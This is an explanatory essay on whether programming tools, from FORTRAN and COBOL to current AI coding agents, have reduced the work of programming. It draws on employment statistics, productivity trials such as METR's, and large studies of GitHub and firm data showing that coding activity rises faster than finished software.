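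A more elaborate way of working isn't enough to show that Engelbart is right, because Parkinson's officials had elaborate procedures too. Engelbart was aware that many steps might contribute little. One of Joe's colleagues believes that about a tenth of the steps people take in a day account for nine-tenths of their progress, and the group has written a program that identifies the steps that contributed most and least to a finished argument. The developer's security scan supports Engelbart if it finds weaknesses that somebody then repairs, and Parkinson if it only produces warnings that people read and dismiss.

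## Did earlier programming tools reduce the work of programming?

In the 1950s, programmers got tools that took over most of the coding they had done by hand. Each program then took far less effort to write, yet many more Americans made software for a living just before AI tools arrived than in 1970. Many people conclude that AI won't reduce the work either. Osmani thinks the pattern is so consistent that the burden of proof should shift to those who expect otherwise. But computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, which may explain more of the new jobs than the tools do.

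### What IBM promised for FORTRAN

In 1954, most programmers still spelled out every machine step, much as in the assembly program in the first section. John Backus and his colleagues at IBM were designing FORTRAN, a language that looked more like algebra. A compiler, a program that translates one programming language into another, would turn FORTRAN code into instructions for IBM's next large computer, the 704. IBM (1954) announced that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

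IBM used "coding" to mean only turning an already worked-out method into machine instructions. Of every dollar customers spent on an average problem, less than 25 cents went to working out the method. More than 25 cents paid people to code and debug, about 25 cents paid for computer time for debugging, and about 25 cents paid for running the finished program. Eliminating coding and debugging would therefore cut the bill by more than half. The computer could also solve almost twice as many problems, because it would no longer be used for debugging.

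IBM also expected people to bring it more problems. Scientists could try more mathematical models, and a much wider range of people could use the 704 without long training. IBM didn't estimate whether the new problems would take up the effort saved on the old ones, so both sides of the present debate could quote this document.

The compiler took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) now spoke of cutting coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been, and reported that their own experience bore this out. They described one programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 translated it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he used them to find the faulty statement, rewrote it and got the right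 answer. He thought coding by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

Three eight-hour days are six times as long as four hours. The programmer saved time by writing fewer lines, although each line took longer. He wrote about 12 statements an hour, compared with the 42 or so instructions an hour he would have expected to write by hand, but each statement replaced 21 instructions. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when its designers choose the case. The three days for writing by hand were also a guess, like the estimate by Lopopolo's team of the time AI had saved them.

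### Programming without programmers

FORTRAN was for scientists and engineers. In 1959, a committee of computer makers and government users designed COBOL for businesses, with statements that resembled English. An instruction to add up an order might read `ADD ITEM-PRICE TO ORDER-TOTAL`. A manager could follow that line, but somebody still had to write the rest of the program and decide whether the total should include refunded items.

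According to the consultant Roger Clarke, languages like these made programmers much more productive in the 1970s. Commentators at the time suggested that programmers wrote about the same number of lines a day in any language, so that their output depended on how much each line did. The 47 FORTRAN statements fit that rule only loosely, because the programmer wrote them more slowly than machine instructions.

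The Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewed seven computer manufacturers about the future of programming jobs for *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974). One manufacturer described "software that can write software" and expected it to stabilise the number of programmers. Others expected managers to use simple languages themselves. The Bureau thought that easier languages and ready-made programs would moderate demand, but still forecast that the number of programmers would grow from 176,500 in 1970 to 250,000 in 1980.

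By the early 1980s, software companies were selling "fourth-generation languages". The term never had an agreed definition, but the idea was that users would describe the report or screen they wanted and the computer would work out the steps. Buyers hoped to clear long backlogs of requests that their programmers had no time for. The best-known advocate was the consultant James Martin, who wrote *Application development without programmers* (1982). He expected that most computers would have to work at least partly without programmers, because the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of people who could program them.

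Some of the work passed to users. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, reported that people routinely used spreadsheets for many tasks that would once have required a custom COBOL program. An accountant who builds a spreadsheet does some of what a programmer used to do, but is still counted as an accountant in employment statistics. *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (2026) makes a similar point about the software industry, which has tried to eliminate programming since the 1950s. The industry has made some programming, such as building spreadsheets, no longer look like programming, but it hasn't eliminated programmers.

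Parnas, a software engineer, explained in 1985 why people kept making this promise. He was arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for the US missile defence programme, and that "automatic programming" would not help. In the 1940s, Saul Gorn had used that phrase for an assembler. Programmers had been punching holes in paper tape themselves, and the assembler let them write a short code such as `CLA` and have the computer punch the holes. Later, people used the phrase for FORTRAN, as Backus did in the title of his 1958 paper, *Automatic Programming*. Parnas concluded that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

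He allowed for one exception. The change might be larger if people could specify what they wanted without describing a method, but he expected the resulting programs to be "woefully inefficient". The request to "show the order total at checkout, leaving out refunded items" is such a specification, and agents now turn requests like it into working programs. A later section discusses whether that makes an agent more than another compiler.

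### Brooks's ceiling

In *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, divided the difficulties of making software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from the software itself, meaning the data it handles, how they relate and what should happen to them. Accidental difficulties come from the means of producing it, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. He took the terms from Aristotle, and "accidental" here means incidental.

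In the checkout example, remembering that each price takes four bytes is an accidental difficulty, and Python removes it. Deciding how to handle partial refunds is an essential difficulty and remains in any language, as does making the total agree with tax rules and the format a payment company requires. Brooks called the need to match such outside rules conformity, and noted that redesigning the software cannot remove it because other people made the rules. Successful programs also keep changing, because users who like them think of new things to do with them.

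Brooks then worked out how much a better tool could achieve. Suppose that accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of all the effort, and a tool removes them completely while leaving the rest alone. The remaining effort is 1 − *a*, so the same people can produce this many times as much:

gain = 1 / (1 − *a*)

If accidental work is half of the total, removing all of it cuts an eight-hour task to four hours and only doubles output. Output would rise tenfold only if accidental work were nine-tenths of the total and the task then took 48 minutes. Brooks believed that by 1986 conceptual work already took most of programmers' time. If so, even a tool that removed all the accidental work would not have doubled their output.

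The same formula explains why the first high-level languages helped so much. He wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, which is possible only if four-fifths of the earlier effort was accidental. Once a language has removed that effort, the next one has less to remove. Parnas agreed that new languages would not improve productivity as much as the first ones had.

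The ceiling holds only for tools that leave the essential work to people. Brooks wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." In the opening example, AI cuts a checkout change from eight hours to two, so it must have taken on three-quarters of the effort. Either much more of the job was still accidental than Brooks thought, or the agent is making some of the decisions he considered essential, such as what happens to partial refunds. Brooks expected the artificial intelligence of his day to help mainly by giving beginners the advice of the best programmers.

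His argument is about output per programmer, and it would hold whether the profession was growing or shrinking. The number of programmers also depends on how much software people want.

### How many people programmed for a living

The US Census Bureau first counted computer occupations separately in 1970 and has changed the categories several times since. The longest consistent series is in *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), a Census Bureau study that converts older figures to the 2010 job categories. The series covers everyone who works in information technology (IT), including support staff and managers. In 2014, only a quarter of these workers were software developers, and another tenth were programmers.

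The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides narrower counts. The table combines its 1970 figure with two from its survey of employers, one from *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and one for May 2022, a month before GitHub launched Copilot.

| Year | All IT occupations | Computer programmers | Software engineers or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 176,500 | no separate count |
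| 1980 | 781,000 | – | – |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | – | – |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 530,730 | 639,250 |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 132,740 | 1,534,790 |

The IT workforce grew tenfold between 1970 and 2014, and its share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent. It had also grown quickly before 1970. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) gives 18,000 mathematicians and information technologists in 1960 and 157,000 in 1970. Those figures exclude programmers, who are grouped with technicians, a group that also more than doubled.

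Between 2000 and 2022, the number of people with the job title of programmer fell by three-quarters, while the number of software engineers or developers more than doubled. The combined total grew by 43 per cent, from 1.17 million to 1.67 million. In the official definitions that Beckhusen reproduces, developers analyse what users need and design the software, while programmers work from specifications drawn up by developers or others. If the job titles are taken literally, the profession moved from writing code to deciding what the code should do.

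Much of this may be relabelling. *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a computing history blog, notes that the Bureau changed its categories in 1983 and 2000, and suggests that some programmers were just given a different job title in the statistics. Counts for 2000 also differ between sources. Employers reported 530,730 programmers, but the household survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) found 689,000 in full-time jobs alone. The household survey figure fell to 485,000 by 2007, long before AI could write useful code, so a later fall in "programmers" is weak evidence that AI is replacing them.

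Forecasts of programming employment have been both too low and too high. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1991), Ed Yourdon predicted mass unemployment among programmers, analysts and software engineers by the end of the decade. He blamed foreign competition and explicitly ruled out better tools as the cause. The IT workforce more than doubled in those ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* forecast 697,000 programmers by 2006, which was too high. In a later careers guide, *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, the Bureau expected the number of programmers to fall by 3 per cent between 2008 and 2018, while software engineering would be among the fastest-growing occupations.

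### Better tools or cheaper computers?

High-level languages removed most of the effort of coding, yet employment in the profession grew. A tool can therefore make coding much easier without reducing the number of programmers. Osmani draws a stronger conclusion, that easier programming caused the growth. To establish that, we would need to know how many programmers there would have been if computers had become cheaper but programming had stayed as hard as it was in 1954.

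Computers became far cheaper. A speaker in the National Academies' *Computers of the Future* compares the $5,000 personal machine beside his desk with a shared one his laboratory had 20 years earlier, which cost 500 times as much ($2.5 million) and did less. Beckhusen links the growth in IT jobs to the spread of personal computers, whose annual sales rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990. Every new owner was a possible customer for software, regardless of the language it was written in.

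The total alone can't separate the effect of cheap computers from that of better tools, as an invented example shows. Suppose people come to want 50 times as many programs and each takes a fifth of the effort, so the work grows tenfold. If cheap computers created all the new demand, the work would have grown fiftyfold without the better tools, so the tools eliminated four-fifths of the jobs there would have been. But if cheap computers alone would have raised demand only fivefold, with cheaper programming responsible for the rest, the work would have grown only fivefold without the tools, so the tools doubled it. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls (its price elasticity of demand), which a later section covers.

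The timing of the growth doesn't settle whether better tools caused it, either. The biggest gains from abstraction came with the first high-level languages, and the workforce grew very fast in the 1960s, but computers were also spreading from laboratories to ordinary firms then. The IT workforce more than doubled again in the 1990s, although Brooks and Parnas had both expected new languages to bring little further gain. That decade's growth fits better with cheaper computers and new uses, including the web.

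The two causes also affected each other. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus recalled that programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer in the early 1950s. He expected that share to grow as computers got cheaper, which was one of his main reasons for proposing FORTRAN. So falling hardware prices encouraged IBM to invest in better languages, and without those languages many buyers of cheap computers could not have afforded programs for them.

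Cheap hardware could also reduce the programming that each buyer paid for. Brooks noted that in 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer felt able to spend $250,000 more on a custom payroll program. The buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s did not, and so bought a standard package and changed the firm's payroll procedures to fit it. One package could serve thousands of firms that might otherwise have employed somebody to write their own. This saved programming work without making coding faster, and the profession still grew.

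AI tools are arriving when most offices and homes in rich countries already have computers. If the earlier growth came mainly from putting computers in places that had none, it's a poor guide to what happens when only programming gets cheaper.

### Housework after the washing machine

People who doubt that AI will save work often mention household appliances. In *If AI Is So Good, Why Are We Working Harder Than Ever?*, the programmer jmcphers writes that people spend as much time on laundry as they did before the washing machine, because they own more clothes and wash them more often. He gives no figures, but historians and economists have studied the question for decades.

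In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances had mostly replaced the work of people other than the housewife. Many American families used to send their washing out or pay a laundress. Once they had a washing machine, the housewife did the washing herself, and more often as standards of cleanliness rose. Modern stoves and heating ended the need to chop wood and carry coal, which had largely been chores for men and children.

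Time diaries give her some support. Joann Vanek, in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), which also covers women with paid jobs, finds that women's weekly hours fell by about six between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 over the century, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

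Ramey's figures show that women's housework did fall, but mostly after 1965, when washing machines and refrigerators were already common and more women were taking paid jobs. Vanek had found that women with jobs did about half as much housework as those without. The women with jobs may have had fewer children or lower standards, but the slack-time version of Parkinson's law would also predict this difference.

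The laundresses' experience matters more for programmers than the housewives' does. A housewife's hours could stay the same while the laundresses she used to pay lost their work, so a study of her week alone would have missed those job losses. Surveys of programmers who still have jobs can miss layoffs in the same way. A software firm can also dismiss a programmer when a tool saves time, which a family could not do with a housewife.

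## How much of the speed gained in coding reaches finished software?

A tool that writes code saves only the time people would have spent writing it, which for many programmers is a small part of the week. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the previous five working days. Coding new features took about 11 per cent of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication. Debugging took 9 per cent, designing systems 6 per cent and code review 5 per cent. Even a tool that wrote every new feature instantly would therefore save only about four and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

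These figures are rough, because only 8 per cent of the 6,000 developers invited completed the survey, and they estimated their own hours. Microsoft was also pushing to improve security at the time, which may have taken time from new features. Microsoft now puts the figure for the whole industry higher, at about 15 per cent of the day for new code, or 25 to 30 per cent with testing and debugging. In their ideal week, the developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed would have spent about 20 per cent of their time coding, so AI tools save time on something that many of them wanted to do more of.

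Brooks's formula from the previous section shows how much extra output such a saving allows. If coding takes 11 per cent of the week and a tool makes it instant, the same people can produce 1 / (1 − 0.11), or 1.12 times as much. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, covers tools that are fast but not instant. If a kind of work takes a share *P* of the time and a tool makes it *S* times as fast:

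gain = 1 / ((1 − *P*) + *P* / *S*)

Suppose coding, testing and debugging take 30 per cent of the time, and an agent does all three four times as fast. Output then rises by 29 per cent if people put all the time they save into the rest of the job. A tool can save a larger share of the time on a task that is nearly all coding, and some of the most striking reported savings probably come from such tasks.

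### METR's developer trials

These calculations assume that AI makes coding faster, but it didn't in a randomised trial from early 2025 that METR (2026) recounts. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

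That result is now mainly of historical interest, because interactive agents had only just appeared when the trial began. But the developers misjudged their own speed, and that still matters for interpreting surveys. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, reports that 132 engineers at Anthropic estimated their productivity gain at 50 per cent in late 2025. They had better tools than the developers in the trial, but they were also judging their own speed.

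In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable estimate, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*, though some posts presented the result as proof of an 18 per cent boost.

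METR had a problem with its study because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks in case METR told them to do the work without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Holding back such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, one takes nine hours and the other takes two, so the total falls from 20 hours to 11, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the task that takes nine hours with AI, the trial records a saving of 10 per cent. The trial also understates the saving when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

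METR therefore thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates. It found other problems that are harder to correct for. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some said the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the trial wasn't always comparing equally good work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

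Reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it saves time, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping them. People may prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. One developer said working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by randomising people instead of tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) analyses three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave AI autocomplete to a random selection of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 13 or 39 per cent. Repeating the experiment with agents would be hard, because few professional developers would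 now agree to be in the group without them.

### From lines of code to releases

To study newer tools, Demirer and colleagues had to compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. That comparison can mislead because engineers have more reason to use a coding tool when they have a lot of code to write. This could partly explain why, in a study Microsoft cites, engineers completed about 40 per cent more code changes in weeks when they used Copilot heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it.

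Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by using a matched event study, which paired each person who adopted a tool with a developer who never did. The matched developer had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active over the 12 weeks before it. The researchers used the previous year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They followed both people in each pair for 30 weeks and compared how much their activity changed. The data cover more than 100,000 developers and come from public GitHub projects and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot.

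The table shows the estimated percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Developers usually keep older tools when they adopt newer ones, so the researchers add the effects together. Commits rise by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 145 per cent with interactive agents added, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents as well. Releases rise by 30 per cent. That figure includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the 145 per cent rise in commits, which is still much larger.

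The percentages are average gains per developer, so they can't be applied to the total amount of code. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. In this study too, interactive agents raised commits more among the least active quarter of developers (217 per cent) than among the most active quarter (62 per cent).

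To check whether commits rise because people adopt tools at busy times, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products that don't write code. Commits rose briefly when people took out a paid GitHub subscription without AI, then returned almost to normal. Among people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits settled 23 per cent higher. Docker may make people more productive, but even if that whole increase came from timing, most of the 109 per cent increase for interactive agents would remain.

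Better models seem to explain why the gains from agents grew over time. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind their tool didn't change during the study.

The estimates for releases are less certain than those for commits. The researchers could include only people who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, which left 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. Those users made 29 per cent more releases. Users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex showed almost no increase.

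### Why more code runs into a limit

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. For example, code becomes a pull request once somebody has checked it and put the pieces together. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If code became 1 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, a firm would use 1 per cent more code per hour of human effort with an elasticity of 1. With the researchers' estimate of 0.25, it would use only 0.25 per cent more, because code is of little use until somebody has checked it.

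A simplified version with a single stage shows what this implies. If code and human effort have equal weight, then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. If code then doubles and effort stays the same, code⁻³ falls to one-eighth, the bracket comes to 0.5625, and output rises to 1.21, a gain of 21 per cent. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero, the bracket comes to 0.5, and output reaches 1.26, so more code alone can raise output by at most 26 per cent.

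This 26 per cent ceiling holds only if human effort at the later stage stays fixed. The researchers call that a significant simplification, since people who spend less time coding can spend more time checking. If code doubles and human effort at the later stage rises by half, output rises by 68 per cent. If both double, output doubles too. Brooks's formula allows larger gains partly because it assumes people move to whatever work remains.

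The full model has six stages, from lines of code to releases, and assigns a weight of three-quarters to the output of the previous stage. Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the results for autocomplete, which directly affects only the writing of code. Starting from the 228 per cent increase in lines, the model predicts gains of about 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent at the five later stages, where the measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent.

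In the same model, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing more code alone. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, which suggests that they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

The close fit doesn't prove that the need for human work holds releases back. The researchers treat their estimate as suggestive, and they assumed the same elasticity at every stage. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how much software a team delivers. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks makes 26 releases a year, even if AI doubles the number of improvements in each one and there are enough reviewers to check them. Extra lines of code may mean little too, because agents tend to write longer code than people do.

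### More apps, but no more use of them

The number of new apps is another measure of finished software. Demirer and colleagues report that developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

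Total use of new apps didn't rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and those for Chrome extensions kept falling. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

The number of new apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. For example, 21 per cent of 40,000 new apps is 8,400, while 14 per cent of 100,000 is 14,000. These are rough figures from different months, but they suggest that more new apps may be finding at least a few users while each gets less attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people just haven't discovered them. Three months may also be too short for an app to find its users, and an app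 with only eight users could still be very valuable to them.

An app with no users still counts toward total work because somebody spent time making it. A developer who saves six hours and spends them on such an app has filled the time without making anything other people wanted. This is close to what Parkinson's civil servants did with their letter, although the developer may have enjoyed the work or learned something.

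### Inside 718 firms

Many developers on public projects are hobbyists or work alone. Chen and Stratton instead studied companies, using records from Jellyfish, a firm that analyses engineering teams' work for their managers. The records combine code, task lists, calendars and AI use for about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

The comparison uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. If one firm gives its engineers an agent in March and a similar firm does so in September, the second firm's results between those months show what would probably have happened at the first without the agent. The estimate will be wrong if the early firms were already on a different path, for example because they were growing faster. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended a lot on security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes,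 which take much longer at some firms than at others.

Autocomplete and chat assistants had small effects, of which only a 9 per cent rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed tasks in Jira, a program many companies use for task lists. Firms mark a task as resolved once the code is running in the live product. The researchers also counted completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 per cent.

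The researchers found no evidence that the same number of tasks now contained more work. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change. This makes the task counts harder to dismiss than a count of releases, though the predictions depend on how people describe their tasks.

Code review seems to have absorbed part of the gain. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggests other reasons why finished work might not increase. Engineers may spend the time saved on extra tests or tidying old code, and cautious firms may use AI for minor bugs instead of the features customers are waiting for.

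Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff and one of more than 13.8 per cent in its engineers. A firm with 100 engineers could therefore have lost ten because of AI without contradicting the result. The study also compares firms with one another, so it could miss a change that affected all of them equally. A later section covers employment across the economy.

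These results and the equation from the first section give a rough estimate of how far the hours needed per finished piece of software have fallen. If a firm's engineers work the same hours as before and complete at most 12 per cent more, the hours per piece have fallen by at most 11 per cent. If the firm also has 13.8 per cent fewer engineers, the fall could be as much as 23 per cent. Both figures are far below the three-quarters in the checkout example. But they are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, and some of the saving may have gone into better software or shorter hours.

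### Why the estimates differ

Both large studies found that coding activity rose more than finished work, but their estimates of the rise in activity differ. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests increased by 65 per cent with interactive agents and 72 per cent with autonomous ones, while Chen and Stratton found an increase of 23 per cent at firms that had bought agents. Part of the difference arises because Demirer and colleagues counted people who had started to use an agent, while Chen and Stratton counted everyone at the firm, whether or not they used one. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and submit 46 per cent more pull requests, and the two halves were equally active before, the firm's total rises by 23 per cent.

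The average developer on GitHub also differs from the average engineer at a firm. The GitHub averages give someone who used to make one commit a week, and can double that in an afternoon, the same weight as a full-time programmer. Engineers at firms are probably more like the most active quarter of GitHub developers, who gained least. Engineers at firms also usually need a colleague's approval before their code goes into the product, while people with personal projects can approve their own. Finally, the GitHub estimates may still include some of the extra activity that comes from adopting a tool at a busy time.

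Averages over a whole population are lower still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, but this increased quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent. Much of that AI code must have replaced code people would have written anyway.

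METR's trials measured hours per task. A developer who runs three agents at once may spend more hours on each task but still finish more tasks in a week, so commits could rise even when single tasks take longer.

### What the counts leave out

None of these figures measures software quality directly. Demirer and colleagues can only infer it from ratings and downloads, and Chen and Stratton see how reviewers reacted to code, but not how well it worked for customers. This gap could bias the results either way. If AI helps people write clearer and better-tested programs, counting releases misses the benefit. If the code breaks more often, tasks that look finished will create more work later. Scientific American quotes a researcher who says that people who use AI more are more likely to have to withdraw changes they have already delivered. Researchers have begun to follow agents' code after a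 project accepts it, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examines who makes the later repairs.

The GitHub and app store data also miss much of the software that firms make for their own use. The Jira records can include it if the engineering team did the work, but they don't show whether anyone benefited from a completed task. Neither study would include a small program that an accountant asks an agent to write to check refunds. Demirer and colleagues excluded tools such as Replit and Lovable, whose main customers aren't programmers. If AI's biggest effect is to let people who aren't programmers make their own software, as spreadsheets once did, both studies underestimate that effect.

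More activity can also harm developers in ways that counts of code don't measure. In the first months of remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20 per cent, while 78 per cent of developers said they felt burned out.

### Will the bottleneck last?

Some of the delay looks temporary. Teams can reorganise their reviews, and better models should write code that needs fewer corrections. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and finished software to narrow as tools take over later stages, and their data show this beginning. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by about twice as much as the number of commits, because they create pull requests themselves instead of leaving that step to a person.

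*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can replace human reviewers. Its main evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which AI has to fix real problems reported in open-source projects. Early systems solved under 2 per cent of them, and by late 2025 the best solved more than 70 per cent. But SWE-bench gives the AI a description of each problem and uses the project's own tests to check the answer. A person reviewing the checkout change may have to notice that nobody thought about partial refunds.

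Some developers already seem to be reviewing less. The number of pull requests that developers and agents merge on GitHub rose about fivefold in the year to October 2026. The number of human reviewers can't have grown nearly that fast, so people must be spending less time on each change or leaving the checking to tools. Most of this growth came after March 2026, when the data in both large studies of coding activity end. Spawn, a firm that lets agents change its online game directly, has removed human review from that step.

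Other limits would remain even if checking took no time. The accounts department has to decide what it wants the order total to include, and it can adapt to only so many new versions of a report in a month. People have limited time to try new apps. In the model, a stage stops being a limit only when it needs no human effort. Until then, speeding up the earlier stages brings a limited gain, and if AI removes one slow stage, the next one limits the overall speed.

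A lasting bottleneck protects the hours spent on the slow part of the job, but not total work. People sometimes see it as good news for programmers because firms will need them for that part. In the shop with 400 hours of work a week, half of it writing code, suppose a tool cuts the writing from 200 hours to 50. If the reviewers can't handle more than the present 50 features a week, faster coding adds nothing to output, and the shop needs only 250 hours of work. If the coders can help with specifying and reviewing, the same 400 hours produce 80 features, and everyone keeps their work as long as the shop has a use for 30 more features a week.

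## What do programmers do with the time saved, and do they work fewer hours?

Programmers have mostly used the time saved to produce more code and to supervise the tools that write it. There is little sign that they do more design or planning, and almost none that they work fewer hours. With six hours to spare, the online shop's programmer would probably make and check more changes of the same kind, and go home no earlier.

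### From writing to checking

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) asked professional engineers how AI tools had changed the time they spent on six activities. In October 2024, 158 engineers answered, and 95 of them answered again six months later. They rated each activity from 1 (much less time) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change.

By April 2025, 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code, and 2 per cent said they spent more. Reviewing code was the only activity with an average above 3, at 3.15. Vella and Blincoe also compared creation (designing, writing and reorganising code) with verification (reviewing, testing and debugging). Among people who answered both times, the average fell from 2.51 to 2.40 for creation and rose from 2.77 to 2.92 for verification. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the increase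 in the gap between the two averages was.

Both averages are still below 3, so the typical engineer didn't report spending more time on verification than before AI. Verification became a larger part of the job because time spent writing code had fallen so much. The ratings can't be converted into hours. An engineer who reports "less time" on testing may mean less time per task or less time per week, and these could be very different if the engineer now does more tasks each week.

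Across the six activities combined, 69 per cent of engineers reported spending less time. Vella and Blincoe think some of the saved time went into what they call supervisory engineering work, which means directing the tool, evaluating what it produces and correcting the result. None of the six labels covers this work. One engineer asked for code to track the width of part of a web page, got something that didn't work, and succeeded only after naming the technique the tool should use. Another described coaching the tool when its first attempt was unsatisfactory. The engineers may not have counted this as "reviewing" or "testing" because they were still writing the code they were judging.

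Supervising an AI tool is a weaker form of moving to higher-level work than Engelbart had in mind. He expected people to take on harder problems, but the average rating for designing was close to 3 both times (2.94 and 2.89). Some engineers spoke of higher-level thinking, but the work they described was mostly steering the tool and deciding which of its suggestions to keep.

The survey covered only people who were still using AI, 41 per cent of them in New Zealand, and it ended before most autonomous agents appeared. An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent has to specify more of it in advance, so directing the AI may take up more of the job now.

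### More coding, less coordination

An earlier study by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source developers with access to GitHub Copilot moved in the other direction. As Vella and Blincoe summarise it, the developers shifted towards coding and away from project management, with the largest changes among the less experienced. Project management included reviewing other people's code and keeping lists of issues in order. Hoffmann's explanation in Scientific American is that developers have less need to deal with each other because "you can do it by yourself now".

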